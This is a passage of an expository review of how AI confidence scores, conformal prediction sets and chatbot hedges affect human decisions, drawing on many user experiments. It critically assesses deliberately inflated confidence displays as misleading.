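If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by showing a higher confidence score than the model's real one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first recorded how 246 people changed their answers after advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and judging incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. People changed their answers only about half the time.

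Vodrahalli and colleagues used these records to predict how people would react to any given score, and then searched for the adjustment that would make their final answers best. If *p* is the real confidence in the recommended answer, the score on the screen, *s*, follows

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *α* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*.

The value of *α* controls how fast the displayed score rises with the real confidence, and *β* sets a minimum. With both equal to 1, a real confidence of 60% appears as 80%, 95% appears as 98%, and no displayed score is below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same.

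A new experiment tested 50 Americans on each task and showed half of them the inflated scores, which improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The scores raised British participants' final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The combined improvement was statistically significant. Accuracy improved more for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time.

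That pattern suggests why the method worked. In the first set of records, people were right only 64% to 73% of the time before they saw the advice, so pushing them towards it was bound to help on average. The push would do harm if the person were the better judge. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that an overconfident AI led people to misuse its advice and an underconfident one led them to neglect it. Both reduced how much the AI improved their accuracy.

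The stronger objection is that the confidence score is false. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. The method also fails to meet Bhatt and colleagues' condition that estimates be well calibrated.

The harm would also be practical. Suppose the cancer tool gives a woman a 2% probability of cancer, and so has 98% confidence in "no cancer". With *α* and *β* both equal to 1, her doctor would see 99.3%, which implies only a 0.7% probability of cancer. If the doctor has to report either "cancer" or "healthy", and the cut-off for "cancer" is about 1%, the adjustment would lead her to send home a woman whom she should have reported as having cancer. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that designers could fit the adjustment to the potential harms in a high-risk setting, but a single adjustment cannot suit patients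 who weigh those harms differently.

Inflated scores may also stop working. Participants got no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to learn that the scores were too high. Doctors who saw enough outcomes could learn to discount them, and might then also discount scores that aren't inflated. Until then, the inflated scores could make doctors overconfident in their own judgement, if Li and colleagues are right that people's confidence aligns with the model's.

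A more honest approach is to adjust the scores to account for what the person's own confidence reveals. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that calibrated scores can still be hard to use well. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 70% probability of disease. The doctor thinks half of them are probably ill and the other half are probably healthy, but 60% of the first half have the disease, compared with 80% of the second. The model's score is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the whole group have the disease. But to use it properly, the doctor would have to treat her own suspicion as evidence against the disease, which no sensible doctor would do.

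A model's confidence scores are called human-aligned if, roughly, the outcome never becomes less likely as the model's confidence or the person's rises. Multicalibration achieves this when the groups are levels of the person's own confidence instead of kinds of patient, and the scores still match the observed frequencies. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea on 703 people who played an online card game with an AI's help. The AI was more useful when its confidence was better aligned with theirs, and adjusting its scores by multicalibration increased both alignment and usefulness.

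Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a decision-maker can use perfect alignment to learn the best policy more efficiently, and data from two experiments suggest that weaker alignment can be enough for this. But to get aligned scores, a hospital would need much the same records as it would to combine its doctors' judgements with the tool's predictions.

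## Giving people a set of possible answers

A confidence score describes one answer, but some cases have several plausible ones. A **prediction set** is a list of possible answers built to include the true one in a chosen share of cases, on average. A longer list indicates greater uncertainty. Sets suit problems with many possible answers. The breast-cancer tool has only two, and a set containing both would be little help to a doctor. But a doctor examining a photograph of a patient's skin may have to consider dozens of conditions, and a short list could save her time.

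### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction makes prediction sets from the output of almost any model. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses cases with known answers that the developer kept out of training. Suppose a developer has 19 such photographs and wants the sets to contain the right condition 90% of the time. As Hullman and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

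1. Score each held-out photograph by how badly its true condition fits the model's prediction. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true condition.
2. Set a threshold. Multiply the target by one more than the number of held-out cases, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, keep every condition with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

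If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.55 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis, 0.10 for melanoma and 0.05 for ringworm, the set contains eczema and psoriasis.

The method assumes that the 19 held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 20 could have arrived is equally probable. The score of the new patient's true condition is unknown, but under this assumption it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The set contains the true condition whenever that score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18 out of 20, or 90%. A new camera or a different mix of patients could make this assumption false.

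This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model gives many true conditions low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets longer. With fewer than nine held-out cases, a 90% target can be met only if every set lists every condition.

### What the 90% refers to

Coverage of 90% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose 80% of patients send clear photographs and 20% send blurred ones. If the sets contain the right condition for 95% of the first group and only 70% of the second, overall coverage is still 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A set that lists every possible condition is even certain to contain the right one, while an empty set, which a patient gets when every condition has a probability below 0.15, is certain to miss it.

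The average is also over the different sets of held-out cases that the developer might have drawn. A particular hospital's coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 held-out cases and about 0.7 points with 1,999.

Even specialists word the guarantee as if it applied to one patient. According to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), a 95% set containing diseases B and D "means that the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The 95% applies to a random patient before anyone has seen the set, but not necessarily to a patient whose set turns out to be B and D. Hullman and colleagues compare this mistake to a common misreading of confidence intervals, and cite medical papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized".

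No method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Some methods come closer by aiming for the same coverage in groups chosen in advance, such as age groups, but they need more data. Developers can also check whether coverage depends on the length of the set. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, using 25,000 ordinary photographs and a target of 95%. Coverage was between 94.6% and 97.8% for every range of lengths they reported, so someone who knew only a set's length could reasonably treat it as about 95% reliable.

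### Testing sets against simpler displays

In an early experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, people who saw sets reported more trust in the AI, and found it more useful, than people who saw only its top answer. But each group had just 15 people, too few to tell whether the sets improved people's own answers.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger preregistered trial with 450 people. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for example as a company or a politician. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets. The sets had the same target coverage as the three-answer lists, and neither group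 saw the model's ranking or probabilities for the answers.

| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy of model's top answer | Average set size | Advantage of sets over three-answer lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The last column gives the difference in people's average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants. The advantage of sets was statistically significant for all three tasks. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with three-answer lists. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

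Sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues kept the same target coverage but lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77. Accuracy was 56.9%, apparently because fewer sets had only one answer.

A list of three answers doesn't show which one the model ranks first, even when the model is almost certain, but a set with only one answer does. No group saw the model's top answer with its probability, so the trial doesn't show that sets work better than a confidence score. For emotions and names, people who saw sets were also less accurate than the model's top answer. For objects, people were more accurate than the model even without help, and sets improved their accuracy further.

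Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared sets with stronger alternatives. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added to make them unfamiliar to the model. One group had no help, while the others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% target. The researchers deliberately included easy and hard photographs, and ones with short and long sets. These are some of the results:

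| Photographs | Average set size | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For the easy photographs, all three displays always contained the right label. People did worse with sets there, probably because they had more wrong labels to look through and no probabilities to guide them. On hard ordinary photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 52. The advantage of the shorter sets over the top ten is uncertain because the ranges of plausible values overlap.

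Sets did better than both other displays on the hard altered photographs, but the longer sets, with about 91 labels, were no better than no help at all. People without help were right 52.2% of the time on photographs with longer sets and 23.6% on those with shorter ones. The method's guarantee does not cover altered photographs, because they are not exchangeable with the ordinary ones used to set the threshold. The sets still contained the right label for 90% of the hard altered photographs because they grew so long, while the top ten contained it for only 60% of those with shorter sets and 20% of those with longer ones. Coverage in other samples of altered photographs was closer to 80%, so the sets' advantage might be smaller in those samples.

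The two experiments are easier to reconcile because they made different comparisons. Cresswell and colleagues held coverage constant and compared short sets with lists that gave no sign of the model's confidence. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared sets that were often long with displays that included probabilities, and coverage differed between the displays. They included many more long sets than a user would normally see, since 56% of the ordinary photographs available would have produced a set with at most one label. Across all the photographs they used, accuracy was 66% with sets, 64% with the top ten, 63% with the top answer and 41% without help. Together, the experiments support using short sets when the model's probabilities are unreliable, but give little reason to replace a well-calibrated probability with a set.

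In experiments with people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that sets could widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Giving every group the same coverage, which other researchers had proposed as a fairness standard, widened the gaps further. This is probably because the model needs longer sets to reach the same coverage for groups whose cases are harder to predict, and longer sets help people less. Making the sets equally long for each group led to smaller gaps.

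### How to choose within a set

A set shows which answers remain but not how likely each one is. With a threshold of 0.85, the doctor would see the same list, eczema and psoriasis, whether their probabilities were 55% and 30% or 16% and 84%. Someone who wants to minimize expected loss can use a calibrated probability to choose the best action, provided she has no private information. Hullman and colleagues point out that there is no single procedure for choosing an action from a set, and describe several strategies people might use.

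People can use a set of possible answers to check an answer they already have in mind. Suppose a doctor gives disease A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, and then sees a 95% set containing only B and C. She might divide 95% between B and C in the same ratio as before, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%, and leave 5% for A. This applies the average coverage to one patient and ignores how the model chose B and C. If she had records of earlier patients for whom the model gave exactly this set, she could use the share who had each disease instead of the 95%. But when there are many possible diseases, most sets are too rare for such records to be useful.

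People can also use a set to narrow their options. In the photograph experiment, about 39% of participants given sets said they looked at the model's suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first. Narrowing saves attention when there are 1,000 labels, or when a doctor has to decide which of many tests to order. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

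The best number of options to show depends on the user's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Suppose a developer can choose between sets of two answers with 90% coverage and sets of five with 98%. The larger sets would raise the expert's accuracy from 90% to 98%, but lower the guesser's from 45% to about 20%.

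A cautious person might instead assume the truth is in the set and choose the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest. Hullman and colleagues explain that Kiyani and colleagues proved this rule optimal for a risk-averse person who knows only the set and its coverage. Suppose sending a patient home has a loss of 100 if she has melanoma and 0 if she doesn't, while referring her to a specialist has a loss of 0 if she has it and 1 if she doesn't. If melanoma is in the set, a doctor following this rule refers her, however unlikely melanoma is.

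The rule does not protect against a condition that the set leaves out. In the earlier example, the set left out melanoma because its probability was only 10%. A doctor who considered only eczema and psoriasis would send the patient home. If the 10% is accurate, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 10, compared with 0.9 for a referral. The ordinary conformal threshold ignores losses, so the set can omit the condition that should determine what the doctor does.

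Recent theoretical work tries to connect sets and decisions more closely. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the sets and the decision rule together to minimise expected loss under the least favourable probabilities the coverage guarantee allows. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to choices that affect the outcome, such as treatments. Each treatment has its own set of likely outcomes. If recovery scores are likely to be between 40 and 80 with one treatment and between 50 and 65 with another, the rule selects the second because its worst likely score is higher. A patient willing to take more risk could reasonably prefer the first.

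### Requiring people to choose from the set

Some systems let people choose only from the answers in a set, so that they don't have to judge when to trust it. A longer set is more likely to contain the right answer, but it can make that answer harder to pick out. Suppose people pick the right answer 80% of the time when it is in a long set with 99% coverage, and 93% of the time when it is in a shorter set with 95% coverage. Their overall accuracy is about 79% with the long sets and 88% with the shorter ones. With even shorter sets that had 85% coverage, accuracy could not exceed 85%. Developers should therefore look for the coverage that gives the most accurate decisions instead of fixing it at 90% or 95%.

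Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a system that gives people a set of possible labels. They used distorted photographs with 16 possible labels and collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also select "Other" and give a label outside it. Those who had to choose from the set did better across all competitive coverage levels. Participants who could select "Other" gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set more often than they found the right answer outside it.

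Restricting people to a set of answers can force them to give a wrong one. A doctor who has found a lump that is missing from the patient's records could not report cancer if the set contained only "no cancer". *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. If removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one, harm occurs exactly when a person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the right answer. For example, if the sets leave out the right answer in 5 of 100 cases, and the doctor would have been right alone in 3 of those, the rate of harm is 3%.

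A developer can estimate this rate before anyone uses the system, from answers that people gave without it. If *h* of *n* held-out cases would involve harm, the method accepts a threshold only when (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the chosen limit. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 cases if none would involve harm, or at least 999 if nine would. The limit applies on average, so the harm could still fall mainly on one group. The method also treats every wrong answer as equally serious.

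Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez tested systems based on five classifiers, again with distorted photographs. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. With a 1% limit on harm, the method ruled out the settings that gave the highest accuracy. A hospital would have to decide whether more correct diagnoses overall justify some mistakes that its doctors would not have made alone. There is less evidence from medicine, but the paper cites a study of a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

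Restricting people's options can also help when they make a series of decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, players chose one burning square to put out. An AI scored the options, and players could choose only those with scores close enough to the best one. The developers choose this cutoff by seeing how well people play, so the action sets have no coverage guarantee.

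At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI alone, measured by how much of the forest caught fire. The second gain is small, and may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best setting after trying about 45. It is still notable because the AI alone did far better than unaided players. The players evidently added something useful once the system had removed their worst options. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues call the game a toy task, and a real fire crew might know of a danger that the AI had missed.

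*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) proposes building the set from the person's judgement as well as the model's. The AI revises the set over several rounds of feedback from the person. The aim is to add correct answers the person missed without removing correct ones they already had. A doctor who suspected melanoma could then influence the set before having to choose from it.

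## What people do when a chatbot expresses uncertainty

Chatbots rarely show a probability with their answers, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. The text may include a hedge such as "I'm not sure", an explanation or links to sources. Researchers have tested how well people make this judgement, and what changes when a chatbot's wording or display gives them more information. Most of the experiments used answers from models released between 2022 and 2024, which made more mistakes than current ones, so the results are a better guide to how people read chatbot answers than to how today's chatbots perform.

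### What readers can tell from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated internal confidence from token probabilities, which participants never saw. Participants read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

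In the table, a lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, and an AUROC of 50% means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers when wording matched the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
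| AUROC, model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| AUROC, readers of ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| AUROC, readers when wording matched the model's confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

Readers of ordinary explanations did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also thought the models were more accurate than they were, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large trivia sample but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the readers' low AUROC as well, because the models' own probabilities were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the same questions.

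In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident when the wording was surer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, but no participant used one. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's probability was low. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get the best results from the same ratings, so the table overstates the improvement. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC 65%, still better than with ordinary explanations.

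Matching the wording did not improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They were better at telling when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to choose a better answer, as with the people who judged incomes with the help of a confidence score.

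### Hedges, plain statements and early mistakes

Outside an experiment, someone who doubts a chatbot can look the answer up. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave people that choice. Participants saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with answers from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin or say they would look up the answer later.

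In the first test, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. A plain opening such as "The answer is" also got nearly 90%. When the opening expressed partial certainty, some participants relied on it and others didn't. The test exaggerates how much wording matters, since participants had nothing else to go on. But the result for plain openings is still important because chatbots seldom hedge unless asked. If people take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, an unhedged wrong answer misleads them about the model's confidence as well as about the facts.

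Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. When Marvin sounded certain about every right answer and doubtful about every wrong one, people made the better choice 97% of the time. Another group heard Marvin sound certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made the better choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although Marvin now sounded certain about every right answer and doubtful about every wrong one. They also relied on hedged answers more than people in the first test had (9% compared with 3%), even though every hedged answer was wrong.

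Unnecessary hedging early on did no lasting harm. When Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds, people made the better choice in 66% of those rounds and 98% of later ones. This suggests a chatbot should err towards hedging with new users, but the evidence is thin. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which probably raised the scores. Users of real chatbots also rarely get the immediate feedback these players had.

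People's preferences may be one reason that chatbots seldom hedge. Developers train models partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. Zhou and colleagues examined public datasets of such choices and found expressions of doubt in 4.5% of the preferred responses and 5.0% of the rejected ones. The difference is slight, but a reward model (a program that learns from these choices to score a chatbot's outputs) penalised doubt heavily. On average it gave plain statements 4.0, expressions of certainty 0.8 and expressions of doubt −1.9. The highest scores thus went to plain statements, which readers mistake for certainty. These models and datasets date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have changed their training since.

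### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resource they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which Kim and colleagues had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing two months earlier. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

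| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Gave the right answer | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Reported using their own internet search | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| Wanted to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer of the wrong answers. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that were not significant. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better. The only significant difference between them in the table is that people wanted to use the AI less when it hedged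 in the first person.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave people no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful in general. People in the first-person group were right on about 76% of the questions with a hedged answer and 74% of those with an unhedged one, well above the 64% in the group that saw no hedges. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet more often when an answer was hedged (34% compared with 23%), but they did not agree with hedged answers significantly less often.

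General caution helps only when the AI is less accurate than people are when they look for answers themselves. Suppose random hedges lead users to check an extra 20% of a chatbot's answers, and users who check end up right 75% of the time, about as often as the group without AI. If the chatbot is right on 50 of 100 questions, users check ten right answers and ten wrong ones. On average, they correct 7.5 wrong answers and replace 2.5 right ones with mistakes, for a net gain of five right answers. If the chatbot is right on 90 of 100, they check 18 right answers and two wrong ones, for a net loss of three. A more accurate chatbot therefore needs to hedge specifically on its wrong answers, and this experiment could not test whether people would use such hedges well.

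Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, citing Kim and colleagues. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that", which their experiment did not test. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their users.

### Marking the uncertain parts

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which of its claims are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show where the uncertainty lies. They asked 192 people eight medical questions from the same collection that Kim and colleagues used, again with four right answers and four wrong ones, this time from GPT-4o mini. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

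- **Whole answer.** A red bar showed one score, which the model had stated itself.
- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Words.** Red shading marked the words with low token probabilities, and users could choose how uncertain a word had to be before it lit up.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
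|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Clicked a link | 56% | No significant change | 32% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No significant change | 25% | No significant change |
| Gave the right answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading the uncertain words red made people agree with the AI more, and this effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This is probably because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, so an answer with a few red words looks mostly sound. A word may also be red only because the model could have used a synonym. Some participants said the shading helped them decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

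Highlights may help more when they are better chosen. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and others in which programmers finished their tasks faster when the display highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit. Highlighting can also make people too cautious. In a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Warren and colleagues also cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

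By contrast, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked fewer links, searched less, and said they relied on the AI more, but they agreed with its answers no more often than people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Participants' comments fit this explanation. One participant did not verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain. In a second analysis, which separated right answers from wrong ones, this group's link-clicking rate was only 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones.

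The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The scores for words came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own statements. A bar, a diagram and coloured text also look different, and the diagram added arguments that readers of the other displays did not see in that form. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and design in practice. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three products, but it cannot show which feature of each one changed behaviour.

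None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. The model's scores were often too confident, which limited what people could learn from them. Checking may not have helped much either, since people who saw no uncertainty information clicked links on more than half of the questions and still got a third of their answers wrong. If so, people who saw the diagram lost little accuracy by checking less, but checking less could lead to more mistakes on questions that a quick search would answer.

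Readers may also need less warning than they once did. When the AI expressed no uncertainty, people agreed with it 81% of the time in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 67% of the time in Villavicencio and colleagues', although half of the answers were wrong in both. Many participants in the second experiment said they already knew that chatbots make things up. But nearly all the participants in that experiment had a degree, and they had the search panel in front of them, so the difference may not reflect a change in public attitudes.

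### What "85%" means to a reader

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one conversation about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong and came with one of five indicators or none. Three indicators expressed only confidence: a label, a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The other two showed icons for sources, one of them with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

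People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when the chatbot expressed high confidence, and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference (3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones). People found it hard to recognise even serious errors, such as a starting dose five times too high.

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so they measured how a confidence indicator changes perceptions, not how much a calibrated one would help. Confidence and correctness did not interact significantly, so their effects can be roughly added. By that estimate, the ratings of right and wrong answers would have differed by about 0.3 points out of 5 if every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, which is a small difference for a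 perfect signal. However, each person saw only one answer and had no reason to believe the indicator, whereas the players in Zhou and colleagues' game learned within about 20 rounds to follow Marvin's wording almost perfectly.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, which is unsurprising because an indicator adds little once people know whether the answer is right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The level of confidence still had a small effect, and trust fell most when the chatbot had been confident and wrong.

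Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for these indicators. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85%" meant:

- the probability that the answer was right
- the share of the answer that was accurate
- the share of the answer that came from the cited source
- a sign that the AI had already checked its work

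Several people switched between these meanings within a single interview each. The meaning they have in mind affects what they do next. Someone who thinks 85% is the chance that the answer is right may decide that a 15% risk is too high for a medical question, but someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer has no reason to check it again. One participant said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

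Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, though, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot less at first than people who saw labels. Their lower trust may have been appropriate, since half of the answers were wrong. A short explanation next to the number, such as "about 85 of 100 answers like this one are right", could make people less likely to read "85% confident" as one of the other three meanings, provided that the developer has checked that the explanation is true.

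### Sources and reasons

A source lets the reader check the claim instead of relying on the model's estimate of its own accuracy, and people already prefer this approach. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided, while asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. For health questions, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for games and entertainment.

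People probably check a chatbot's answers less than they say they do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. People also did less research of their own when they had the AI's answers. Nearly everyone without AI reported searching the internet, compared with only about a fifth of those who saw unhedged answers.

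Sources can increase trust even when nobody reads them. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw source icons trusted the chatbot more at first than people who saw a percentage, although the sources appeared only in a screenshot and couldn't be clicked. The interviewees complained that checking real links took too long and that chatbots had sent them to websites that didn't exist. They preferred to see the relevant excerpt in the conversation, so that they could compare it with the claim straight away.

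Opening the sources seems to help. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Other research they cite found that people engaged more with evidence when they could open it with a button on the page than when they had to follow a link.

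Chatbots could also explain why they are uncertain. If a chatbot says "two of the articles give different dates" instead of "60% confident", the reader learns what to look up, not only that the answer might be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes research on explaining a model's uncertainty when it checks factual claims. According to the thesis, an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its output, which can give people unjustified confidence.

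The same danger applies to reasons for doubt. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about two carts that collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by recommending a wrong answer. The model gave these reasons because it was instructed to, and a reader who trusted them could have abandoned the right answer.

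## Testing whether a display helps

Many of the displays in these experiments changed what people said or did without improving their decisions. A team that wants to use a display should therefore decide what would count as success before testing it.

### What studies measure

A study can record how much people say they trust a model, how often they agree with it, how often they check its answers, how often their final decisions are right, and how serious their mistakes are. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

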